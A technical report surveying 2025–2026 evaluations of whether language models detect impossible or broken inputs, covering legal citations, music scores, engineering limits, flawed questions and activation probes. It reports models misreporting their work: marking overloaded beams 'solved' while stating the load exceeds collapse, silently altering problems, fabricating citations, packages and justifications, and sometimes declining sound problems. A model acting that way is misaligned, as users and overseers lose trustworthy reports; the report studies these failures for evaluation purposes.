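The last input comes from a sample in *From One-Shot Generation to Incremental Music Composition* (2026), where the text in quotation marks names the accompanying chord.

Asking the same questions without the score shows how many of them a model can answer some other way. When Dai and colleagues removed the images from a subset of OmniScore-Bench, GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 83% to 0% on pitch questions. It fell only from 84% to 60% on comparing altered fragments of music, so the text of those questions revealed a lot about the answers. Sol still gave correctly formatted answers to 268 of the 270 questions. The prompt asked only for an answer in a fixed format, which may have discouraged the model from saying that the score was missing.

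MSU-Bench has a similar control in which small models received only the title. Qwen3-4B got 23% to 30% right, depending on the level, compared with 13% in the main test, where it had the full ABC text. The two runs may have used different questions or model versions, but the result hardly supports the paper's conclusion that titles are of little use. One sample question is about the opening key of a piece called *Solfeggietto in C minor*, so the title suggests the answer.

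The fault in a broken score should go in the middle of the tune, in a bar that the meter requires to be full, because removing a note from the first bar often leaves a legal upbeat. A program has to add up the note lengths to confirm the fault, because compiling the file isn't enough. If a quarter note is missing from a LilyPond score without written bar lines, every later note starts one beat early, and LilyPond still produces a clean page.

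## Testing legal citations

Because a legal citation only points to its content, a model can read every part of it correctly and still be dealing with a case that doesn't exist, or one that says something else. Citations therefore need three separate tests:

| Test | Question | Example of a fault | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Does the citation follow the rules for writing citations? | `A.2d 916, 1123` for `916 A.2d 1123` | A parser |
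| Existence | Is there a decision with this name at this address? | `972 S.W.2d 485` for `973 S.W.2d 485` | A lookup in a complete database |
| Support | Does the decision say what the writer claims, on the page given? | `830 F.3d at 511` for `830 F.3d at 514` | Reading the decision |

*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) gives the example of the wrong volume number. The correct and incorrect citations are both well formed, so a format check can't tell them apart. It also can't catch the most serious error, a well-formed citation to a decision that doesn't exist. Such a citation is still a broken input. When a real citation is attached to a false claim, the input is sound and the error is in the claim.

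### Six models and the *Bluebook*

US lawyers format citations according to the *Bluebook*, a long and intricate manual. A 2026 benchmark tested six models on 2,058 questions about its rules. An earlier version appeared in 2025, but all figures here are from 2026.

In the main tasks, a model received the details of a source, such as the parties, court, volume and page, and had to write the citation. The answer had to match the key exactly, including italics and small capitals. The models got 42.6% right on average, ranging from 22.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 51.3% for Claude Opus 5. The average gives more weight to the kinds of source that law-review footnotes cite most often.

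The researchers also tried dividing the work. The model only had to identify the parts of the citation, and a conventional program put them together by the rules. These are the average percentages of correct citations for some of the tasks:

| Task | Model alone | Model plus program |
|---|---|---|
| Short form of a case already cited | 71.5 | 100 |
| Federal statute, printed edition | 60.2 | 89.0 |
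| Full case citation | 52.7 | 77.0 |
| Full case citation with later history or a note | 29.5 | 39.0 |
| Court filing | 18.1 | 67.0 |
| Statute from an electronic database | 6.6 | 58.3 |

Giving the model the rules helped less than giving it the program. With 17,000 to 67,000 tokens of relevant *Bluebook* excerpts in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 42.2% to 63.1%, compared with about 79% with the program. The program made no mistakes on these questions when it received the right parts, so the remaining errors came from misidentifying the parts or passing them on in the wrong fields.

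Many of the errors are harmless. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol got 25.3% of the law-review citations right, but 64.5% if the grader ignored typeface. More than half of its failures were purely typographical, and a reader can still find the right case from a citation without small capitals. Other errors are serious. One task was to cite *Hyde v. Martin*, an unpublished decision, using details given in the prompt. The model only had to format them, but one answer gave `283 So. 3d 1199`, a correctly formatted address that doesn't exist.

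Most of these tasks test how well a model writes citations. The short-form task comes closest to testing reading, because the model has to pick out the parts of an existing citation. When the program did the formatting, all six models answered all 65 of these questions correctly. Models probably read ordinary case citations well, so a deployer should worry more about whether a cited case exists and supports the claim.

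### Finding citations to nothing

Liu and colleagues tested both whether a cited case exists and whether it supports the claim. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, and planted errors in half of the excerpts. They added 300 statements that language models had written about what a case decided, and checked each of these by hand.

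They ran five models as agents that could look up citations in CourtListener, a free database of US decisions, search the web and read opinions, with up to 30 steps per excerpt. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with similar tools. The table shows the percentage of each kind of error that two of the agents found:

| Error | How Liu and colleagues made it | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
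|---|---|---|---|
| No such case | Replaced the address with an invented one, such as `446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183` | 100 | 94 |
| Name and address don't match | Took one of the two from another real case | 100 | 84 |
| Wrong page | Moved the page reference to an earlier page of the decision | 53 | 4 |
| Misquotation | Replaced a word or two with synonyms | 95 | 72 |
| False claim about the ruling | Changed its meaning, or used a false statement by a language model | 83 | 66 |

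The perfect score on non-existent cases is less impressive than it looks because the invented citations use series of law reports that don't exist. A parser with a list of real series could reject them without looking up the cases. A fake such as `283 So. 3d 1199`, which names a real series, would be a harder test.

The low scores on wrong pages partly reflect missing data. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, because page numbering often comes from commercial publishers. The agents couldn't have checked the pages cited from those opinions, however well they read.

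GPT-5 found 84.4% of the planted errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Code found 62.8%, and 76.1% of its flags were right. Without tools, GPT-5 found 58.2%, and 36.9% of its flags were right. About a quarter of the citations in the full dataset contain an error. A carefully written brief would have a much lower proportion, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

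Failed lookups are a common cause of false alarms. The test excerpts contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener couldn't find, many of them identified only by a number from a commercial database. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as false, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 through other sources, in one case by finding a court document that cited the same decision. A checking tool should report "not found in this database" separately from "does not exist".

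Some of the apparent false alarms were correct. The agents found more than ten mistakes made by the people who wrote the briefs, including `216 F.3d 659` where the writer meant `276 F.3d 659`.

Liu and colleagues also measured how often models invent citations when drafting documents. They gave eight successive ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting requests and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% were false for the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.2% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, and 6.6% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. These rates cover only missing cases and mismatched names, not real cases that fail to support the argument. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

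### Real cases that don't support the claim

Checking only that a cited provision exists can miss almost all of the errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and their answers cited numbered legal provisions 5,140 times. Of these citations, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to a real provision that didn't support the claim, and 1.6% pointed to a provision that didn't exist. A perfect existence check would therefore have caught about one faulty citation in thirty. The share of correct citations ranged from 23.1% for Nemotron 49B to 90.3% for GPT-5.4.

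A language model graded these citations, but in 91% of the cases they checked, a team of three legal reviewers agreed with it on whether an answer contained a faulty citation. The proportions would probably differ for US case law. Statutes often have consecutive numbers, so a wrong number is likely to belong to some real law, while an invented volume and page number may well not match any case.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) gave models the text of the cited page so that they did not have to look it up. Each prompt contained a paragraph with one citation marked, and the model had to decide whether the page supported the claim. Verma took real citations from court opinions and briefs and corrupted some by substituting a different case or changing only the page number.

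The 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Verma then tried a stricter prompt that told models to check the specific page and look for any quoted words. These are the percentages for court opinions:

| Model | Wrong pages caught | False alarms | Wrong pages caught, stricter prompt | False alarms, stricter prompt |
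|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 4 | 52 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 11 | 68 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 60 | 13 | 73 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59 | 12 | 78 | 36 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 35 | 78 | 49 |

The same stricter prompt can be worth using with one model and harmful with another. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 15 percentage points more of the wrong pages, while its false alarm rate rose by one point. Gemini 2.5 Flash's false alarms tripled. Verma concludes that the prompt made models more skeptical in general without making them more selective, which fits the Gemini result but not the Claude one.

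Models' explanations for their verdicts are unreliable. In one example, a brief quotes a decision as saying that courts must analyze statements in context. Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, where the decision discusses competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and claimed that the page "explicitly says" something close to the quotation. It invented a similar justification for about two-thirds of the wrong pages it missed.

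When the missed citation included a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time. An ordinary text search could have flagged those cases, as long as it allowed for ellipses and bracketed changes.

Some of the misses may not be real errors, since a decision can make the same point on several pages. Legal analysts who reviewed a small sample agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time. The experiment also provides little evidence about how well models read notation, because they already had the right text and only had to compare it with a claim.

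### Citations that reached a judge

Lawyers who don't run these checks can be sanctioned. On July 10, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit ruled against a former employee of the Florida Department of Corrections and sanctioned the employee's lawyer. The lawyer's reply brief cited two opinions that didn't exist and included at least five invented quotations, according to Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026). The lawyer filed the brief without catching them, and the department's side reported them to the court.

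The lawyer withdrew the statements but never explained where they came from. The judges suspected AI use but did not establish it. They struck parts of the brief, ordered the lawyer to pay the department's legal fees for pursuing the sanctions, and referred the matter to the court's conduct committee.

In a Delaware federal case, the court itself found authorities that AI had invented. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a magistrate judge held that three attorneys had broken professional conduct rules and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility for its errors, but was not fined.

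Opposing lawyers found the false citations in a New York federal case. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that the judge ended the case as a sanction and later ordered the attorney responsible to pay the opposing lawyers nearly $39,000.

Opponents don't always notice fabricated citations. Verma describes a 2025 California appeal, *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in which the other side apparently learned of them only when the court demanded an explanation. The court declined to award the opponents any of the sanctions money, partly because they hadn't alerted it to the fabrications.

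These cases can't show how often AI gets citations wrong. A tracker that the Eleventh Circuit cited lists more than 1,000 court decisions about AI hallucinations, but there is no matching count of filings in which lawyers used AI and every citation was right. The list also leaves out errors that nobody noticed. Its growth could come from more AI use, more errors per filing or more careful checking by courts.

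The cases also overrepresent fabricated decisions, which a lookup can expose, compared with real decisions that don't support the argument. The published accounts rarely identify the model or include the prompt or full reply, so it's usually impossible to tell whether the lawyer ignored a warning from the model.

### How often models admit that they can't verify

Chen and colleagues came closest to measuring unprompted warnings. They asked models without a database to list the cases a lawyer should cite in a given situation, and compared the answers with the citations in the court opinion the situation was based on. They counted a reply as an abstention if the model named no case as its answer and said that it was uncertain or couldn't verify or identify the citation.

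Three small models were each asked 9,798 questions. With no instruction about uncertainty, Qwen3-14B abstained 10.2% of the time, and Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B never did. With an instruction not to guess, Qwen3-14B abstained 30.1% of the time, Mistral-7B 1.7% and Llama-3.1-8B 37.3%. Almost none of the answers were correct under either prompt, so each model still gave wrong citations in most of its replies even with the instruction.

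The main experiment tested 21 models, and the best at this task, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored below 7 out of 100. For 20 of the models, more than 94% of the low-scoring replies on the retrieval tasks named a specific case or citation. Some of those may have been real and relevant cases that the original court hadn't cited.

Models may abstain more often in ordinary use than they did in this test, because the system prompt told them to act as a legal research expert and list citations directly. The models are also small or no longer current. Above all, the task was to recall citations, whereas a user who pastes in a brief gives the model citations to read.

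Another of Chen and colleagues' tasks gave models a paragraph containing one citation, and they had to say whether its volume, series and page were correct. For a model without a database, the honest reply is often "I can't verify this", but the scoring rules had no category for it. The rules gave full marks for confirming a correct citation, 40% for wrongly objecting to one, and 20% for missing an error.

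If half of the citations were correct, a model that approved every citation would score 60, and one that objected to every citation without offering a valid correction would score 40. Sixteen of the 21 models scored between 41 and 48, so they must have objected to many correct citations. Chen and colleagues conclude that models are better at checking citations than at recalling them, but these scores support that conclusion only weakly.

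In the study by Liu and colleagues, the prompt gave agents the option of marking a citation as "pending". GPT-5 did so for 33 of the 132 real citations that CourtListener couldn't find. That was the right response to inconclusive evidence, but GPT-5 didn't give this warning unprompted.

To measure those, a tester could paste in a paragraph that relies on a well-formed citation to a case that doesn't exist and ask the model for something else, such as a summary of the argument. Repeating the test on the same paragraph with a real citation in its place would measure false alarms.

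## Testing whether the model notices that an input is broken

When a model summarises a brief without mentioning that one of its cases doesn't exist, the summary doesn't show why. The model may have been unable to find the fault, or it may have found it and carried on. Telling these apart takes three measurements on the same input. Here they are for `CC(C)(C)(C)C`, the impossible string from the chemistry section:

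| What to measure | Question | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model do the underlying calculation? | How many bonds does the second carbon have? | 5 |
| Does it recognise the fault when asked only about that? | Can this string describe a possible molecule? | No |
| Does it flag the fault when asked for a full answer? | What is the compound's molecular weight? | A flag |

The tester should ask each question in a separate conversation, because asking whether a string is valid hints to the model that it might not be. The tester should also ask all three questions about the valid string `CC(C)(C)C`, to count false alarms.

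The results help determine the remedy. A model that can't count the bonds needs a parser. If a model counts them correctly and rejects the string when asked, but still reports a molecular weight, a different prompt or a separate validity question may be enough.

### Beams loaded past collapse

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, took all three measurements on engineering problems, using 12 models and 4,860 calls in October 2026. One kind of problem involved a steel beam that collapses above a certain load, and the other involved a turbine disk that bursts above a certain speed.

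Two solvers that use different methods computed the limit for each design. Yang and Wang then set the stated load or speed at a known distance from it:

m = d/c − 1

Here c is the limit and d is the stated load or speed, so the problem is impossible when m is positive. For example, one beam collapses at a load factor of 1.701, but the load factor in the problem is 2.211, so m = 0.30 and the load is 30% above the collapse load.

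Each problem required several numbers and one overall status, "solved" or "cannot solve", with no mention that some problems were impossible. For the beams, three of the four numbers have a value at any load. The fourth, the bending moment that remains after loading and unloading, has no value if the beam has collapsed. Separate questions tested only whether the model could calculate the limit.

The table shows the main test. A false alarm is a sound problem that the model declined in whole or in part. A call that returned no usable answer counts as a miss if the problem was impossible.

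| Model | Impossible beams rejected (of 20) | Impossible disks rejected (of 18) | Sound problems solved (of 38) | False alarms (of 38) | Limit questions passed (of 10) | No answer (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 20 | 18 | 38 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 20 | 18 | 38 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 20 | 18 | 37 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 19 | 17 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 18 | 17 | 33 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
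| Fable 5.1 | 15 | 17 | 38 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 7 | 12 | 31 | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 19 | 10 | 6 | 18 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3 | 18 | 34 | 0 | 10 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 17 | 38 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Opus 5 | 1 | 9 | 38 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 36 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

Opus 5 solved every sound problem and passed every limit question but rejected only 1 of the 20 impossible beams. Imprecise arithmetic can't explain the misses, which included beams overloaded by 10% and 30%. Even the least precise model had a median error of 0.014% on the limit questions, about 700 times smaller than a 10% overload. But the limit questions were separate calls on selected designs, so they don't show what the model calculated in any particular miss.

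GPT-6-Luna rejected 19 of the 20 impossible beams, which looks excellent until one sees that it also declined 18 of the 38 sound problems.

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol also rejected all 32 impossible problems in a second set, some of them only 0.01% past the limit. Across both sets, each model rejected all 70 impossible problems and none of the 70 sound ones. By the formula in the section on test design, catching 70 out of 70 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 4.2%.

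### Asking only whether the design is possible

Yang and Wang then wrote 40 new beam problems and 40 new disk problems, half of them impossible, and asked about each in different ways. In one version, the model only had to say whether the structure could reach the stated load or speed.

Asked this way, Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs and none of the 40 sound ones. When it had to give a full answer, it accepted 21 of the 40 impossible designs as "solved". Gemini 3.8 Flash, tested only on the beams, rejected all 20 impossible ones and none of the sound ones in the short question, but accepted 6 of the impossible ones in full answers. Both models could therefore judge whether a design was possible, but their full answers did not always reflect this.

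The short question helped GPT-6-Luna in a different way. When asked for full answers, the model declined 10 to 13 of the 20 sound disks. When asked the short question, it declined none of them and rejected 14 of the 20 impossible disks.

### "Solved", with the violation stated

In the main test, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave 74 answers that accepted an impossible design. Yang and Wang sorted them by what the reply contained:

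- 27 stated that the load or speed exceeded the limit, or printed a limit below it, and still reported "solved". All came from the two Opus models.
- 29 gave numbers that fit a changed version of the problem.
- 18 showed no sign that the model had checked the limit.

In one reply about the beam loaded 30% past collapse, Opus 5 wrote that the load exceeded the collapse load, but still gave a value for the remaining moment and marked the problem "solved". A person reading the whole reply might catch this, but software that reads only the status would pass the impossible design along.

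The 29 answers to a changed problem look like silent repair. Most of them involved the beam's middle support, where a stronger and a weaker section meet. Standard theory uses the weaker one, but the problem text didn't say so. The models used the weaker section on sound beams where the choice affected the answer, and the stronger one only where it made an impossible beam possible.

The missing rule also partly excuses the models' answers, because most of the impossible beams could carry their load if the stronger section counted. But six would collapse either way, and Opus 5 rejected only one of those. When Yang and Wang stated the rule and said the data were exact, Opus 5 rejected 5 of the 20. It accepted the other 15, even though 13 of those replies stated that the load was too high.

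The counts of stated violations are approximate. A text-matching program assigned the categories. A second language model categorized 94 sampled replies without seeing the program's rules or labels, and it agreed with the program on 83 of them.

It is still unclear why a model would write "solved" under its own statement that the beam has collapsed. Opus 5 rejected 18 of 20 impossible beams when the question asked for three good numbers along with the impossible one, but only 14 of 20 when it asked for the impossible number alone. This doesn't fit one possible explanation, that a single status for four numbers forces the model to discard three good answers to reject one. If that were the reason, asking for fewer good answers should have made rejection more common.

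Scores also varied between runs. In three runs within about ten days, Opus 5 rejected 1, 3 and 0 of the same 20 beams under the ordinary prompt. Yang and Wang couldn't record exact model versions, so a change by the provider may have contributed.

This experiment tests models on impossible specifications. The problems are written in ordinary engineering text and numbers, which the models could evidently read. The closest equivalent in an input format is a readable string that describes something impossible, such as a carbon atom with five bonds. The experiment doesn't show how a model would handle an unmatched parenthesis or a notation it reads badly.

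### When recognition is mostly suspicion

Asking directly about faults has a large effect on other kinds of question too. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, gave four older models 1,000 flawed science questions, mostly collected from students. The table shows how often each model identified the problem, as a percentage:

| Model | Asked to answer | Asked to answer, and to say if something prevents it | Asked whether the question has an issue |
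|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35 | 49 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11 | 40 | 95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 25 | 91 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10 | 28 | 75 |

In one question, a deck starts with 543 clubs, and Jake holds 561 of them and then returns 111. GPT-4 answered 93, which is 543 − 561 + 111. When asked whether the question had an issue, it answered that Jake held more clubs than the deck contained.

But all 1,000 questions were flawed, so the high scores in the last column may partly reflect a tendency to find fault with any question. Ahn and colleagues also removed malformed text and other faults they considered too obvious, so the test leaves out much of what a parser would reject.

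Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, did include sound questions, and their results show how much this matters. They took 575 ambiguous questions, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film, and 425 clear ones. Ten models answered the questions and, separately, judged whether each was ambiguous. These are the percentages for five of them:

| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Clarification requested, ambiguous questions | Clarification requested, clear questions |
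|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76 | 52 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 62 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55 | 30 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69 | 62 | 4.9 | 5.4 |

Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it. There is good evidence that they rarely ask, at least when they have been asked to answer directly, but weaker evidence that they recognise ambiguity. GPT-4o called 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 62% of the clear ones, so it distinguished the two only slightly. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification about as often on clear questions as on ambiguous ones. These models had much less reliable judgements to act on than Opus 5 did when it separated possible from impossible designs without an error.

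An ambiguous question isn't broken, but like `POINT(2 48)` with no stated coordinate order, it calls for a question to the user.

Adding Wikipedia passages to the prompt cut GPT-4o's false alarms on clear questions to 36%. GPT-4o also identified fewer of the ambiguous questions (62%) and stopped asking for clarification. Extra material in a prompt may likewise make a model less likely to flag a problem with a format, so a test should include the documents that real users attach.

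### Doubts that stay in the reasoning

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that the reasoning models of early 2025 caught fewer faults than ordinary models. It tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises, missing information or unknown answers. It also compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models that developers had trained them from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less often on average.

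The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects these models had trained on most. For some of these tests, Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything before the final question of a problem. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts and used them to answer the question. Letting s1.1 reason longer raised its accuracy on answerable problems, but it abstained on unanswerable ones no more often, and sometimes less often.

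The reasoning contained more doubt than the final answers did. Grading only the final answer therefore understates what the model noticed, but that is the part most users see. On most datasets, nearly all abstentions were justified. A small language model did the grading and agreed with people on 88% of a sample.

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that reasoning models that did well on solvable questions abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that lacked essential information. Even after more training, models detected missing information more often than they abstained because of it.

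Some reasoning models sometimes reach no answer instead. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems*, report that models such as DeepSeek-R1 were more sensitive to unreasonable problems but often wrote very long replies that reached no conclusion. In the beam experiment, Gemini 4 Argon also gave no answer for 15 of the 20 impossible beams, ten times because it reached the 45-minute limit and five times because of a technical error. A tester should count these cases separately, because the user doesn't get a wrong answer but doesn't learn what is wrong with the input either.

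### Faults that look normal

Whether a model flags a fault depends heavily on what the fault looks like. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) gave 17 open-weight models 270 programming requests that no code could satisfy. Some required something mathematically impossible, while others named a software package that doesn't exist. Another 91 were solvable, most after a small change such as replacing the invented package with a real one.

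Models wrote ungrounded code for 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. The remaining 15% were acceptable answers of other kinds, such as code that used the correct name of a misspelled package. There was only one false refusal in 1,547 responses to the solvable requests, so these models had plenty of room to refuse more. The table shows the percentage of impossible requests that led to ungrounded code, by model size:

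| Model size | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible but nonexistent packages and features |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84 | 88 |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49 | 71 |
| 80 billion and over | 32 | 61 |

A model can often work out that a request contradicts itself or a known theorem, but it needs a lookup to tell whether a package called `dotenv-vault-lite` has been published, just as it does to check a legal citation. No such package has been published, yet 16 of the 17 models explained how to use it.

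The models invented code 94% of the time when given nonexistent packages in npm, the main JavaScript registry, but only 14% of the time when given misspelled names of real packages. The grading accepted any answer that used the right package, whether or not it mentioned the misspelling, so in some of the accepted answers the model may have corrected the name without saying so. This does little harm when only one real package is a likely match.

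In 19% of the ungrounded answers, the model warned that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, and then wrote the code anyway. Dasu and colleagues count these as failures. Under this report's definitions they are flags, but weak ones, because the warning is lost if someone copies only the code. Dasu and colleagues did not separately ask the models whether each request was possible, so the experiment can't show how many of the other failures came from models that could have recognised the problem.

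The wording of the request also mattered. Requests phrased as routine work for internal documentation produced ungrounded code 64% of the time, compared with 43% for requests from someone learning the language. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) tested 15 models and found direct contradictions easier to detect than complex or procedural errors. This is a reason for format tests to report misses separately for each type of fault.

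### A signal inside the model

A tester with access to a model's internal workings can look there for signs that it recognizes a problem, without asking it a question. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, did this with 11 open models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Their prompts paired possible with impossible problems in mathematics and code. One impossible problem was to evaluate the Python expression `(1).startswith("1")`, which fails because `startswith` works on text and 1 is a number.

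Du and Hu recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. After removing the variation that possible prompts share, they subtracted the average for possible prompts from the average for impossible ones. This difference is a direction, and they scored each new prompt by how closely its activations point along it. The average AUROC was 0.939. AUROC is the chance that a random impossible prompt scores higher than a random possible one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

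The score was available before the model wrote anything, yet the models often answered anyway. Du and Hu examined replies from four models to 50 impossible prompts per model and subject. None of the replies was a plain refusal, although some pointed out the fault in other ways.

To test whether the direction affects behaviour, they added it to the activations while the model was writing. In Mistral-7B, this turned answers to sound problems into objections 33 to 35 percentage points more often than adding a random direction did. Subtracting it suppressed objections to impossible problems. The effect was uneven in the other three models, and in Qwen3-14B it failed for mathematics.

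The direction was nearly unrelated to the one that makes models refuse harmful requests. Du and Hu conclude that the models register the impossibility but that the signal doesn't reach the mechanism for refusing. This is plausible, but a model may not be able to use a signal that an outside program can extract. Du and Hu also acknowledge that there may be other mechanisms for declining that they did not measure.

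In *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) come closest to changing the notation while keeping the content fixed. They translated 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants from English into French and Greek, and trained a classifier on activations from six models to tell solvable from unsolvable problems.

The classifier did slightly worse in Greek than in English, with an AUROC about 0.03 to 0.04 lower for the Gemma and Qwen models. The prompt made a much larger difference. On the unsolvable problems in English, Gemma-4-31B's written verdict agreed with the classifier 27% of the time under an ordinary prompt and 76% of the time when the prompt allowed the model to call a problem unsolvable. In Greek, agreement rose from 29% to 79%. But with that permission, the Gemma and Qwen models also declined more solvable problems in French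 and Greek than in English.

Zoumpoulidi and colleagues treat the classifier's output as the model's internal belief. That is a generous reading, because the classifier learned from the correct labels and used activations from the model's written reasoning, which may already have mentioned that something was missing.

### From impossible beams to broken notation

None of these studies corrupted a specialised format such as SMILES or WKT. The code prompts come closest, since `(1).startswith("1")` is syntactically valid Python that fails when run, much as `C#C=C` is syntactically valid SMILES for an impossible molecule.

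Models have recognised faults in engineering and science questions without flagging them, so they probably do the same with other faults they can detect, such as a carbon with five bonds or a polygon shaped like a bow tie. The map tasks in GeoBenchX suggest the same, since Claude Sonnet 4 tended to offer a solution even though the prompt told it to reject impossible tasks.

A model may not notice that an input is broken if it reads the notation badly. The small models in LilyBench missed `\key xx \nonsense` even though the prompt asked them to find errors. Adding a separate question about whether the input was valid wouldn't have helped, because checking that was already the task. For such notations, a parser is the better check.

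Some newer models are much better at rejecting the impossible beam and disk problems. Opus 4.8 rejected none of the 20 impossible beams, Opus 5 rejected one, and Opus 5.5 rejected all of them. The older two could already calculate the limit, so the improvement was mainly in rejecting the problem, not in doing the calculation. Other recent models still rejected fewer than half of the beams. Haiku 5.5 rejected 7 of the 20, and Gemini 4 Argon rejected 3.

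Most of the other experiments used open-weight models or models from 2025 and earlier, so their miss rates are probably too high for Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1-Sol, though still a fair warning to anyone running a small or older model. The perfect scores cover only two kinds of problem, each with a single numerical limit to check. A molecule or a map can be broken in many more ways, so before relying on the model's flags, a deployer would need to ask it the three questions about both sound and broken inputs in the actual format.

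## Predicting that the model will misread a sound input

When a model misreads a sound input such as `CC(C)O`, the string contains no fault to find, so the only possible warning is a sign that this particular model is likely to get this particular input wrong. There are four places to look for one:

| Signal | How to compute it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask the model, before it answers, how likely it is to be right | Ordinary access to the model |
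| Unfamiliarity of the text | Average how improbable each token of the text is under the model | The model's token probabilities |
| Internal classifier | Train a small program to predict failures from the model's activations | The model's weights, plus examples of its successes and failures |
| Disagreement | Put the same content in several equivalent forms and compare the answers | Several calls per input and a program that does the rewriting |

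The same test works for all four. The forced run from the section on test design shows which sound inputs the model misreads. A useful signal is stronger for those inputs than for the ones it reads correctly, and AUROC can again measure how well the signal separates the two groups.

Most of the experiments below tested signals for predicting wrong answers of any kind, on coding tasks, exam questions, damaged prose or arithmetic. None tested whether such signals predict misreading of molecules, maps, scores or citations. The results show roughly how good the signals can be, but they are indirect evidence about misreading a format.

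### Asking the model in advance

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut gave Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 Python tasks. Each model estimated its probability of success on each task and attempted the task separately. The researchers switched off extended reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate.

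Every model was overconfident, meaning that its average estimate was higher than its success rate. But most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. A model can be overconfident and still tell them apart perfectly. Suppose a model solves half of its tasks and states 90% for every task it will solve and 80% for every task it will fail. Its average estimate of 85% is far too high, but its AUROC is a perfect 1. Someone who trusts every answer above 50% will miss all the failures, which they could catch by checking every answer below 85% instead.

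In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered a model nine work contracts in a row, each for a coding task. The model earned $1 if it accepted and succeeded, lost $1 if it accepted and failed, and could decline at no cost. It also saw the results of its earlier contracts. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one, and they ran 512 of these nine-contract sequences.

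If a model accepts a share h of the contracts it can fulfil and a share f of those it can't, its average profit per contract is (h − f)/2 dollars. Accepting every contract or a random half of them earns nothing on average. A model that predicted its own performance perfectly would earn 50 cents per contract.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved a lot. Barkan and colleagues attribute this mainly to accepting fewer contracts, because the models' AUROC rose only slightly. But declining contracts at random earns nothing, so the stricter models must already have been able to tell likely successes from likely failures, and being stricter let them use that ability. The models' decisions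 were roughly rational given their own estimates, but those estimates were too high. A deployer should therefore choose the cut-off from test results rather than rely on the percentage the model states.

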